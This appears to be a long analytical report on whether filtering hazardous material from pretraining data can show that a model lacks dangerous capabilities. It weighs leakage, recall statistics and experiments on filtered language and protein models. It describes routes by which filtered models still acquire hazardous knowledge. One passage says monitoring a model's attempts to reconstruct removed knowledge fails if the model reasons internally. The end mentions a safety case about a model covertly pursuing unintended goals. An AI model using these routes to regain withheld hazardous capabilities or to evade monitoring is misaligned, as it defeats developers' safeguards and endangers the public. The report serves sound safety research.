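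TypewriterLM would probably have done badly at working out missing knowledge from general science. It answered 27.9% of questions correctly on the harder part of ARC, a school science test with four options per question, where guessing would yield 25%. Talkie scored 35.6%, compared with 51.6% for Qwen3-4B, a modern model with less than a third as many parameters. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, talkie's instruction-tuned version also struggled to fill in missing passages, a task on which recent reasoning models scored over 90%.

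Larger date-limited models would be a better test. Levine and colleagues planned to release a successor comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the summer of 2026. They also estimated that enough old text exists to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT. In September, however, *Time Machine Experiments* still described talkie as one of the largest date-limited models.

### Later text in old corpora

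Talkie can name the US president in 1936 and some of the laws he signed, although its training data was supposed to end with 1930. Levine and colleagues had screened each document with a classifier that looked for sequences of words out of place before 1931. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version had still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal legislation. The 13-billion-parameter version had also learned some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

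The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives examples of how later information can get into a collection of old texts. A book from 1925 may have a new preface in its 1960 edition, a library catalogue may list the wrong date, and an editor may add footnotes long after the author's death. When transcribing old texts, Levine and colleagues avoided scanning systems based on language models because these sometimes inserted modern facts.

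TypewriterLM knew about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to a problem with catalogue dates. For a journal or other series, the catalogue date can be the year the series began, so a filter that relies on it may admit volumes published decades later.

An apparent discovery by a date-limited model may therefore come from a missed document. The same is true of a model trained on data filtered for hazardous content, and this filtering is more difficult. Experts can disagree about whether a paper is hazardous, but a newspaper from 1936 is clearly later than 1930.

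Arbitrary facts can help reveal contamination. Nobody in 1930 could have deduced that Roosevelt would be president in 1936, so if a model meant to be trained only on text up to 1930 consistently gives the right answer, its training data probably included later text. A discovery in physics is harder to interpret because the model might have derived it. If the same model also gives correct names and dates for later events, its apparent discovery is more suspect.

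A model's failure to recall later events is weaker evidence that its corpus is clean. Luo and colleagues asked several date-limited models about 1,744 historical events, some before and some after each model's cutoff. To meet their strict criterion, an answer had to give the right year and some correct information not in the question. Their relaxed criterion did not require the year.

| Model and cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
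|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Talkie, 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Hla's model, 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The figures are for versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. Talkie scored zero for later events under the strict criterion even though it had learned about Roosevelt, so the test evidently misses some contamination. The low rates are also partly due to poor recall. Talkie described only about half of the earlier events correctly, even though its corpus probably covered most of them. If it recalled leaked events equally well, a rate of 0.9% would mean that documents about roughly 1.7% of the later events had leaked. The true figure could be higher, because leaked events probably appear in fewer documents, which makes them harder to recall.

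Researchers also measure how well a model predicts descriptions of events from different years, giving less predictable descriptions a higher "surprise" score. Levine and colleagues tested talkie on nearly 5,000 descriptions from the *New York Times* and found that its surprise scores rose for events after the cutoff, particularly those in the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off.

*Lüshi-1840* (2026) shows why such a curve does not prove that a corpus is clean. In tests of a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, surprise rose gradually, starting before the cutoff. It also rose in models without that cutoff, including one whose training collection contained the test text.

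The early rise occurs because the court chronicles that dominate the later part of the Chinese corpus end in 1820, and officials did not compile the next reign's until 1856. Scientific writing may have a similar delay, since textbooks and reviews often cover a finding years after its publication. The training data for a model with a cutoff of 1911 might therefore contain little about the physics of the preceding few years, which would put the model at a disadvantage compared with a physicist working at the time.

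When text about a discovery has leaked into a model's training data, the model's success in making that discovery is hard to interpret. Failure is more convincing evidence. The leaked text would normally help, so a model that still fails probably can't make the discovery from its clean text alone. This conclusion applies only to the model and prompts tested.

### How far the comparison extends to filtered models

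The failures of date-limited models such as talkie are weak evidence that a filtered frontier model would fail too, because talkie is much weaker than the systems whose developers would want to make an inability argument. It scored 49.8% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, compared with 48.8% for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.55 billion parameters. Modern wording accounts for some of talkie's difficulty. When Luo and colleagues selected questions on fairly timeless subjects and rewrote them in an older style, talkie scored 52.3% and GPT-2 XL scored 41.2%.

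The discoveries are also unusually difficult. General relativity required a new understanding of space and time, while a filter typically removes methods that people developed within accepted science. A date limit also removes every textbook published after the cutoff, but a developer who deletes documents about one technique keeps most later science, including modern textbooks whose authors may have learned from that technique. Those books can contain useful concepts and measurements even if they never mention the technique.

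Users may also know more than a researcher would tell a date-limited model. Like the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment, someone seeking withheld knowledge often knows that a method exists and roughly what it does, which narrows the search.

In other respects, a date-limited test makes discovery seem easier than it is. The researchers know the correct answer, so they can pick out one good idea among many bad ones. A user who does not know the answer has to check each idea. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) emphasises that mathematical consistency cannot settle which theory describes the real world. General relativity predicted that starlight passing near the Sun would bend twice as much as a Newtonian estimate. Both predictions were coherent, and astronomers had to observe an eclipse in 1919 to decide between them. A model reasoning from textbooks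 may likewise suggest several plausible techniques, and the user would have to experiment to find out which of them works.

A model can also make good predictions without finding the general principle behind them. 张 describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all followed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different and incorrect law for each system. Because the model was specialised for orbits, the result is only indirect evidence about general-purpose models trained on physics textbooks.

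### Original results by systems in 2026

Frontier systems have gone well beyond the small programs that talkie wrote. In May 2026, according to 张, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan considered this a conceptual advance because the system introduced some new, small-scale abstractions instead of using brute-force search. He noted that it also combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

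IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes another study, in which Google DeepMind's systems solved nine open Erdős problems, two of which had been open for 56 years. The systems used Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs, so the result did not depend on whether a human grader found the answers plausible. The proofs are strong evidence that models can reach conclusions their training documents do not state.

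The physics evidence is closer to the case where a user supplies the goal. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in classical physics, quantum mechanics and cosmology. When some of its answers differed from the experts', the researchers rechecked and found errors in their own calculations. The model could not simply have memorised published solutions, although it may have learned from similar problems.

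The physicist Suvrat Raju thinks current models still lack the scientific taste to choose a worthwhile question. That matters less for misuse if the user already has a question, though checking an answer can still require considerable expertise. Sky News Arabia describes another experiment in which ChatGPT and Claude chose a topic in high-energy physics and drafted a paper together in a few hours, but people needed weeks to check it.

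In November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint proposing a new approach to quantum gravity. He had worked on it extensively with GPT-6 Astra. IO+ reports that the work used about 400 million tokens and received a mixed response. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim identified problems caused by the AI, and the critic Peter Woit called the preprint a "publicity stunt". The preprint is poor evidence that GPT-6 Astra could discover new physics alone, because Chandrasekaran worked with it and other experts dispute the result.

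Other tests suggest that models do worse on unfamiliar science. In *InquiTree*, Cui (2026) turned 30 neuroscience papers into simulated research projects. At each stage, an AI agent proposed a subtopic or an experiment, and got hints if the proposal did not match the paper. The agent then saw the experimental result and decided what to do next. Finally, a language model compared the agent's conclusions with the paper's. The score also depended on how much of the necessary evidence the agent had found.

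Cui compared each model's performance on papers published before and after its training cutoff. All the models except DeepSeek-R1, including GPT-5, o3, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did worse on the later papers, possibly because they remembered some of the earlier ones. Across all the papers, the best average score for conclusions was only 0.295.

The models also had trouble recognising false results. Cui sometimes replaced an experimental result with a plausible but incorrect one. When the models judged these results outside the simulated project, many did about as well as guessing. During a project, the rate at which they repeated an experiment after a false result could fall below chance. A model that reasons its way to a missing technique may therefore accept an early mistake and build the rest of its answer on it.

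This evidence has limits. The sample was only 30 papers, all from one field, and splitting them by date left even fewer on each side of the cutoff. The models dated from 2025, and developers do not always disclose exactly what was in the training data or when it ended. Later papers might also have been harder for reasons unrelated to the cutoff.

Part of the contrast may arise because a mathematical proof can follow entirely from known definitions, while a conclusion in neuroscience may depend on a measurement that no general principle implies. Cui leaves open whether the drop came from missing facts or from a more basic weakness in reasoning beyond familiar material. A later model might reason better but would still lack the measurements.

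## What models trained on filtered data still know

Experiments with date-limited models and invented family trees give only indirect evidence about filtering. A more direct test is to train one model on a filtered corpus and another, in the same way, on the full corpus, then compare them. In several teams' tests, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered ones on the removed subject but usually kept some of the ability.

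A model trained on filtered data can still score above chance for several reasons. Suppose it picks Clara's grandmother out of four names more often than chance. The filter may have missed a document that names her, or the model may have combined the parish register with the school form. The model may also have used general knowledge, having learned from other families which names were common among women of that age. Or the question may reveal the answer, for instance if Anna is the only woman listed.

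A model that combines the two records shows compositional leakage. Transfer also draws on documents outside the target class, but it may only improve the model's guesses. It isn't leakage if the model learned the answer from a document the filter missed, or if the test question gives the answer away, because those are faults in the filter and the test.

### WMDP-Bio with the options shown and hidden

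O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion were half web pages and half specialised text, mainly scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and examples of following instructions.

The researchers compared two filters. The term list alone removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the final phase. The two-stage filter, which added the classifier, removed about 5% in the final phase.

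The table gives results on the two corrected versions of WMDP-Bio, one with 868 questions and the answer options shown, the other with 1,076 questions and the options hidden. Random guessing scores 25% on both. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

| Main phase | Final phase | Options shown | Options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
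| Term list | Term list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list | Term list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Term list and classifier | Term list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Term list and classifier | Term list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Filtering did not noticeably harm general ability. The filtered models scored near chance only when the answer options were hidden. None of the four scores on that version differs clearly from the 25% expected from guessing, because the standard error for a test of this length is about 1.3 percentage points. With the options shown, the filtered models scored 34–37% and kept between half and two-thirds of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing.

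Shortcuts could account for much of this difference. The version with the options shown leaves out the 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly without seeing the question, but it keeps those that only one or two of them got right this way. Tested this way, the three models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1% on the full set, which works out to 33.5%, 28.7% and 26.8% on the 868 questions left after removing the 405. A model with no hazardous knowledge might therefore score around 30% on this version, not far below the filtered models. The comparison is rough because the three models were more capable and could use their own knowledge of biology to rule out options.

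The filtered models evidently exploited such cues. Two of them scored 49% and 57% on the 405 excluded questions. In another experiment, the researchers tried to suppress the knowledge further by training filtered models on biology papers that a language model had rewritten to be wrong. This often raised the models' scores. False documents are unlikely to have taught them the right answers, so O'Brien and colleagues suspected that seeing biological vocabulary had helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

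Extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the unfiltered model's score by 2.1 points and a filtered model's by 2.0, so the drop from 43% was not due to unfamiliarity with the format.

### Evidence against strong leakage

Missed documents, combination and transfer would each have raised the models' scores when the answer options were hidden. Those scores stayed at chance, so none of the three can have restored much of the tested knowledge in a form the models could use immediately.

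The replacement text strengthens the evidence against leakage. To keep the share of scientific text about the same in the final phase, the researchers replaced the documents removed by the two-stage filter with others that contained listed terms but had been approved by the classifier. Much of this text was probably general biology and medicine. The model was therefore trained without the target documents but with more text on neighbouring subjects, which is most likely to contain the premises of a missing fact.

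Comparing the two filters gives a similar result. In the final phase, the term list alone removed nearly 4 million more documents than the two-stage filter. These documents all contained technical terms, but the classifier labeled them harmless. If a model could rebuild many answers from such documents, the model trained with the two-stage filter throughout should have scored clearly higher than the one trained with the term list throughout. The two-stage model scored 25.7% against 24.4% with the answer options hidden, a difference within sampling error, and the two were level with the options shown.

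Some of those documents would not have been useful premises, because both filters raised many false alarms. Even the two-stage filter removed a news story about oil prices, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament and a forum question about protecting program code.

The researchers inferred from the low test scores that the filter's recall was high enough, because labelling enough documents to measure it on the real corpus would have been too difficult. A developer who reasons this way cannot then use that recall as independent evidence that the model lacks the capability.

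The models were also fairly weak. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio. That model scored 36.3% with the options hidden, compared with 46.3% for the slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This was only 11 points above guessing, which made a small amount of leakage hard to detect.

The tests also gave the models no chance to write out their reasoning, which had helped Balesni and colleagues' models combine separately learned facts. O'Brien and colleagues asked no free-form questions and did not train the models to hold a conversation. The chance-level scores are so far good evidence that a 6.9-billion-parameter model did not rebuild the tested facts during training, but weak evidence about what a larger model could work out when asked.

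Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one of them trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. That model resisted attempts to make it comply with harmful requests no more reliably than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, while a general tendency such as rudeness does not depend on such documents. A model can presumably learn rudeness from ordinary fiction and arguments, even if a filter has removed the worst examples.

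### Knowledge supplied in the prompt or by search

A filtered model can still answer questions about hazardous text in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the target class. They designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the prompt included the abstract.

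Each abstract contained the answer, so the test mainly measured reading comprehension. It still showed that the filtered models had kept enough vocabulary and general biology to use the kind of technical text the filter had removed.

A system with web search can find text that was filtered out of the model's training data, so what the model knows is only part of what the system can do. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the text directly, which limits how much the model adds. This is a good argument when a single page states the answer.

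The reply is weaker for a jointly hazardous set, because the user may not know which harmless pages belong together. A capable model might find and combine them. A search tool that brings the premises together can make this much easier, since models join facts more readily when both are in the prompt. The developer could filter the search results too, but a filter that judges each page separately would also pass the harmless premises.

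Another safeguard, Circuit Breaking, could help. It trains a model further to disrupt its internal processing of a chosen subject. In the researchers' tests, it impaired the models' answers even when the abstract was in the prompt, but no defence withstood further training combined with supplied text.

A filtered model's ability to use supplied text can also be an advantage. A company that keeps its model's weights private could give all users the filtered model but only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material.

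### Anthropic's smaller reduction

Chen and colleagues found a much smaller effect than the *Deep Ignorance* study did. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a stated uncertainty of 0.4 points. It did not significantly reduce the harmless abilities they tested, including chemistry and biology.

The team described this as a 33% reduction because the model's lead over random guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. This calculation assumes that a model with no relevant knowledge would score exactly 25%, but Chen and colleagues describe no correction for questions that can be guessed from their options. If such guessing were worth 4 points, the lead due to knowledge would have fallen from 4.7 points to 1.8, leaving 38% of it rather than two-thirds.

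Harmful documents that the filter missed are another likely cause. The researchers chose a threshold that preserved harmless abilities, and a stricter one might have caught more harmful documents. They also checked samples of the flagged text and found that it matched the content they wanted to remove, but this kind of check can only reveal false alarms, not missed documents.

Combination and transfer are also possible explanations, since the model kept its general knowledge of chemistry and biology. One pair of scores is not enough to separate these causes, so the experiment is weak evidence for or against compositional leakage. Knowing the model's size might have helped in interpreting the result, but the team described it only as "medium".

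### Filtering individual tokens

A document filter must keep or remove a whole article, even if only one paragraph concerns the unwanted subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology. The experiment is relevant to leakage because biology contains many of the premises for medical conclusions.

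Their classifier used the surrounding text to judge whether each token was medical, since a word like "virus" might refer to a disease or to a computer program. In one version, the researchers replaced medical tokens with a placeholder. In the other, they left the tokens visible but did not train the model to predict them. They noted that a model might still learn something about medical terms by reading them in context, and cited *Connecting the Dots* among the related work.

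The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. After filtering, the largest ones scored around chance on two multiple-choice medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced their scores in biology but not in more distant subjects.

Rathi and Radford also trained the largest models to chat, asked them common health questions in free form, and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. Token filtering made the answers about ten times less correct by Claude's grading, and document filtering had a milder effect. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

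The sample answers show no sign that the models had worked out medicine from biology. But some answers were barely coherent, so the models may have lacked the words to express a medical conclusion even if they could infer one. A filter that removes whole documents leaves more medical vocabulary in the corpus. Models with 1.8 billion parameters are also too small to reason well about most subjects, so their failure is weak evidence about larger models.

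The filtered models retained some information about which words were medical. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could separate medical from other tokens almost as well for the filtered models as for the unfiltered one, but it had difficulty distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease.

The document-filtered model did better than the token-filtered ones on one of the exams and on a broader set of medical questions. All the models had similar amounts of biology to draw on, so some of the document-filtered model's advantage probably came from medical passages that its filter missed in the documents it kept. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2 as a precedent, since it learned some basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents.

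When the researchers flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a slight increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. They could partly compensate for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold for removing text, but this also discarded more harmless text.

The classifier looked for tokens related to medical knowledge, so even accurate labels would miss any text that improves a model's medical ability without containing such knowledge. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this possibility, which would include both combination and transfer, but their experiments did not measure how much it contributed.

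### Transfer between proteins

Proteins allow a cleaner test of transfer because public databases record which organisms they come from. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The filter used database labels instead of a classifier's predictions, so it should have missed relatively few viral proteins. The strictest version also removed non-viral proteins with sequences closely related to viral ones.

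In one test, the models predicted how mutations would affect a protein. The researchers measured the correlation between each model's ranking of the mutations and laboratory measurements, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The test had no answer options for the models to exploit. The table gives the increase in average correlation from the smallest model to the largest, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The filter in this comparison removed all proteins labelled as viral.

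| Proteins tested | Gain without filtering | Gain with filtering | Share of gain kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 | 36% (13–60%) |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 | 99% (96–103%) |

The gain of 0.071 probably came mostly from transfer. Viral and non-viral proteins obey the same physical laws, so a larger model may learn general patterns about which changes disrupt a protein. At the two largest model sizes, filtering harmed predictions of viral proteins' stability less than predictions of their biological fitness. Maiwald and colleagues consider this consistent with non-viral proteins being more informative for some predictions than for others.

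Transfer between viral families was weaker. When the researchers removed only some families from the training data, a 650-million-parameter model became worse at predicting hidden letters in those families' sequences but changed little on the others. It evidently needed examples from a family to predict that family's sequences well. This resembles the difference between derivable and arbitrary facts, because a model can learn general properties of proteins from many sources but learns the details of a particular family mostly from its own sequences.

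Results for viral proteins also varied a lot around the average. In the 3-billion-parameter model, six of the 31 sets of viral measurements, all from the same family, accounted for more than half of the total drop. The drop was statistically clear only for that family. The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some differences between sizes may be due to chance.

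Further training on measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed, raised a filtered 3-billion-parameter model's average correlation for viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214. This was still 0.091 below an unfiltered model given the same training. Further training on the removed proteins restored most or all of the lost performance. A developer's claim about a filtered model therefore needs to specify what further training the model might receive, even if that training includes no data from the target class.

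### Why the gap widens as filtered models improve

Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models, measured as the gap between the scores of unfiltered and filtered models. But larger filtered models were also better at predicting mutations in viral proteins. At the smallest size, the filtered and unfiltered models performed about equally. Both scores rose with model size, but the unfiltered model's rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by only 0.071, which opened a gap of about 0.125.

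A widening gap is good evidence that the filter removes something useful. But to argue inability, the developer needs to know the filtered model's absolute capability. If a model became hazardous once its score had risen by 0.05, the filtered 3-billion-parameter model would already be hazardous, even though its gap was the widest.

Filtering can therefore delay a capability without preventing it. If the unfiltered protein models had improved by the same amount with each doubling in size, they would have gained 0.071 by the time they reached about 70 million parameters. By this rough estimate, filtering made a 3-billion-parameter model perform like a much smaller unfiltered one on viral proteins.

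Rathi and Radford measured how much filtering delayed learning by estimating the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For their largest document-filtered model, the estimate was about a thirtieth of the computation that the filtered model had used. For the version that replaced medical tokens with a placeholder, it was less than a seven-thousandth. This figure probably extends the trend beyond the range they tested, because their smallest model used roughly a nine-hundredth of the computation of their largest. The filtered models still became better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones.

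The gap might also stop widening. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model might learn dangerous skills from a few samples that slip past the filter. A model that reasons better could also learn them by combining harmless documents. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at inferring hidden facts from training data, and later systems have proved mathematical results that nobody had published. The trend was measured in models too small to do this, so it may not hold for more capable ones.

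Filtering may make it easier for a developer to notice a model trying to work out what was removed. Rathi and Radford expect that an advanced model would have to reason at length about a subject missing from its training data. This would give a monitoring system more text in which to detect the attempt, but only if the developer can monitor the model and the model reasons in writing rather than internally.

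### Larger models and missing twins

The largest filtered model whose size is stated in these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues call for larger ones, partly so that developers can estimate how well filtering will work as capabilities increase. Maiwald and colleagues cite another study that found a widening gap in language models of up to 5 billion parameters, but this does not extend the evidence to larger models.

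Developers also filter the training data of models that they release to the public. It is difficult to tell what the filter achieved, however, without an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. A low score on hazardous questions may not be due to the filter, and a high score may still be lower than it would have been without filtering.

Maiwald and colleagues describe this problem with Evo 2, a genome model whose developers excluded the genomes of many viruses from its training data. Other researchers improved some of its abilities by training it on the excluded material, but they had no unfiltered version for comparison, so they could not measure how much the original exclusion had weakened the model. For a frontier language model, that comparison would require a second training run of the same size.

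## From a recall figure to a claim of absence

A developer who wants to use a filter's recall as evidence that a model lacks a hazardous capability could argue as follows:

1. The estimate of the filter's recall is sound.
2. The missed documents are too few to teach the model the capability.
3. The model cannot gain the capability from documents outside the target class.
4. The system in use gets the knowledge from nowhere else.

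Therefore, the model lacks the capability.

A developer with a sound recall estimate knows roughly how much of the target class is still in the corpus, which helps show that the missed documents are too few. The estimate does not support the last two premises, so those need other evidence.

### Whether the recall estimate is sound

Suppose a filter catches 990 of 1,000 labelled target documents. If these are a random sample of the target class, a 95% confidence interval for the filter's recall runs from about 98.2% to 99.5%. At the lower end, the filter misses about 1.8% of target documents, nearly twice the 1% it missed in the sample. A larger sample would narrow the interval.

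The sample is rarely random, however, because the developer would have to know where the target documents are to draw a random sample of them. Suppose 5% of the target class consists of documents unlike any in the sample, such as scanned lecture notes, and the filter catches only half of these. Its true recall is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 96.6%, and it misses more than three times as many documents as the developer thinks. Labelling more documents from the same sources would not reveal the error.

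The developer could instead check the documents that remain after filtering. Suppose experts read 3,000 random documents from a filtered corpus of 400 million and find none that belong to the target class. By a standard rule of thumb, they can be 95% confident that missed documents make up less than 3/3,000, or 0.1%, of the corpus, but that could still be almost 400,000 documents. To lower that limit to 1,000, the experts would have to read 1.2 million documents and still find none. Reading documents that scored just below the filter's threshold would be more efficient, but would miss those the classifier confidently misclassified. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update on technical safeguards, says it is difficult to ensure that all the harmful material is gone from datasets of this size.

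These problems are good reasons to report a range instead of a single figure, and to test the filter on kinds of document that its designers did not use. The estimate still has value, because the developer can take the lower end of the range and check whether the rest of the argument holds.

### How often a fact gets past the filter

Suppose a fact appears in 100 target documents and the filter's recall is 99%. If each document has a 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others, the probability that at least one does is

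1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

So a filter with 99% recall will probably leave the fact somewhere in the corpus. If a capability requires three such facts, each in its own 100 documents, the probability that all three remain is 0.63^3, or about 25%. For ten facts it is about 1%, which suggests that filtering protects better against complicated methods than against simple ones.

The number of missed documents depends heavily on how common the fact was to begin with.

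| Target documents containing the fact | Average number missed | Chance of missing at least one | Chance of missing at least ten |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10% | Practically zero |
| 100 | 1 | 63% | Less than one in a million |
| 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 100 | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |

These figures assume that the filter's mistakes are independent, which is rarely true. A classifier makes the same decision about every identical copy of a text. It may also do poorly on a whole language, badly scanned pages or the slang of a particular forum. If it misses one document of that kind, it will probably miss others.

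Correlated mistakes can make it less likely that any document gets through, but much more likely that many do. Suppose the 100 documents are really five texts with 20 copies each. The chance that anything gets through falls from 63% to about 5%, but if one text does, all 20 copies are in the corpus. With independent mistakes, the chance of missing 20 or more documents would be practically zero.

The probability that several facts all survive filtering also depends on whether they appear in the same documents. If the same 100 documents contain all three facts, one missed document supplies all of them, so the probability is 63% instead of 25%. This is realistic because someone who writes about a method often describes several of its parts. The developer can reduce the risk by deleting duplicates before training and by measuring recall separately for each language, format and subject. An average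 recall of 99% is compatible with a recall of 80% for some group of documents, and a fact that appears in 100 documents from such a group would still appear in about 20 after filtering.

### How many exposures a model needs

A missed document may do little harm, because a fact usually has to appear many times in training before a model learns it. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) measured how many of these appearances, called exposures, small models need. They wrote biographies of 20,000 invented people, each with six facts such as a birth date and an employer, and mixed them into a large collection of educational web text. Some people's biographies appeared once, and others up to 256 times. The researchers then gave the trained models the beginning of a sentence about a person and checked whether the models completed it with the right fact.

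The models, which had about 42 million parameters, rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer. The share of facts they completed correctly rose from 20% to 80% as exposures increased from roughly 10 to 100. By this standard, one or two missed documents would almost certainly be too few to teach such a model a fact.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) gives higher figures for models with 360 million parameters. Researchers inserted invented facts into the training data and tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. The two experiments are hard to compare because completing a familiar sentence is a different task from answering a question about it.

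Neither experiment establishes a safe number of exposures. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) points out that there may be no clear moment at which a model has learned a fact, and proposes measuring accuracy as a function of how often the model has encountered it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that in OLMo, a language model with public training data, the probability of a correct answer rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the fact's frequency. A filter with 99% recall makes a fact about a hundred times rarer on average, so the model is less likely to learn it. But a fact that appeared in 10,000 target documents would still get about 100 exposures, enough for Lu and Zhang's small models to learn most facts.

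The exposures also need to be varied and fairly frequent. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reviews an experiment in which models learned invented facts through many small updates, each of which gradually faded unless the fact came up again. It also describes evidence that models can answer questions about a fact after fine-tuning only if they saw it in several phrasings during pretraining. Twenty copies of one missed text are therefore probably less dangerous than 20 independent accounts, and a single missed document early in a long training run may have almost no lasting effect.

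The premise becomes less secure for larger models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a finding that accuracy on rare facts rises steadily with the logarithm of model size. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites similar evidence that larger models memorise more of their training data. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), models needed fewer presentations to memorise rarer sequences. Models with 12 layers needed about four-fifths fewer when a sequence's frequency rank was ten times higher (rarer sequences have higher ranks). After a switch to new data, the largest one-layer model, with only 57 million parameters, learned some sequences from a single presentation. Memorising a sequence is simpler than learning a fact well enough to use it, but the result is a good reason not to rely on any fixed minimum.

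The number of exposures a model needs to learn a fact also depends on how it is trained. Lu and Zhang found that models trained with a 4-bit number format needed 1.52 times as many exposures to web-text facts as models trained with a 16-bit format, although their overall prediction error differed by only about 2%. A developer who compared the formats by that error alone would not notice how much they differed in learning rare facts. Here the 4-bit format made facts harder to learn, which is the safer direction, but a change in the other direction would lower the number of exposures needed with little improvement in overall prediction error. Training on the same corpus several times also gives the model another exposure to every missed document with each pass.

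To allow for all this, a developer could aim for a large margin. For a fact in 1,000 target documents, a recall of 99.99% would leave 0.1 documents on average, far fewer than small models need. But to be 95% confident of that recall, the developer would have to test the filter on about 30,000 randomly chosen target documents and find that it missed none. O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 labelled papers, so even catching every target document in the collection would not have been enough.

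### What recall leaves out

Recall counts only target documents. Suppose two corpora are identical except that only the first contains the parish register and the school form. A filter that removes every document naming Anna as Clara's grandmother has 100% recall on both, but only the first corpus still implies the fact after filtering. Since recall is the same for both, it is no evidence about whether the model can gain the knowledge from harmless documents.

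An imprecise filter may also remove some of the premises by accident, but a more precise classifier could leave them in the training data with the same recall.

A more promising reply is to widen the target class until it includes enough premises to block every known route to the hazardous conclusion. Taken to its limit, this strategy defines the target class as every document that could contribute to the capability. By definition, the model then can't gain the capability from documents outside the class. But the uncertainty about harmless documents becomes uncertainty about recall, which the developer can no longer measure, because nobody can label a document correctly without knowing everything a model might infer from it together with all the others. An expert can recognise a hazardous protocol by reading it, but can't tell from reading a trigonometry textbook whether it supplies the last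 missing step of some derivation.

Widening the target class also means removing much more of the corpus. Suppose a corpus of 100,000 documents has 1,000 in the target class, and the developer widens the class to include another 20,000 on general science. With 99% recall, the filter now removes at least 20,790 documents, more than a fifth of the corpus. It also misses 210 target documents instead of 10, although most of the additional ones are only premises. *International AI Safety Report 2025* gives programming as an example of the conflict between safety and usefulness, since skill at writing code helps with both legitimate work and attacks on computer systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs and damage to dataset quality among the obstacles to filtering at scale.

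How much this matters depends on what the model is for. A model that answers questions about train tickets doesn't need most of biology, but a research assistant sold to hospitals does.

A developer who keeps the science has to argue that the target documents were necessary for the capability. Such claims are easy to believe but hard to support. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines one from Google DeepMind, which had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that the model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and enough awareness of its own situation, and that tests indicated it did not have both.

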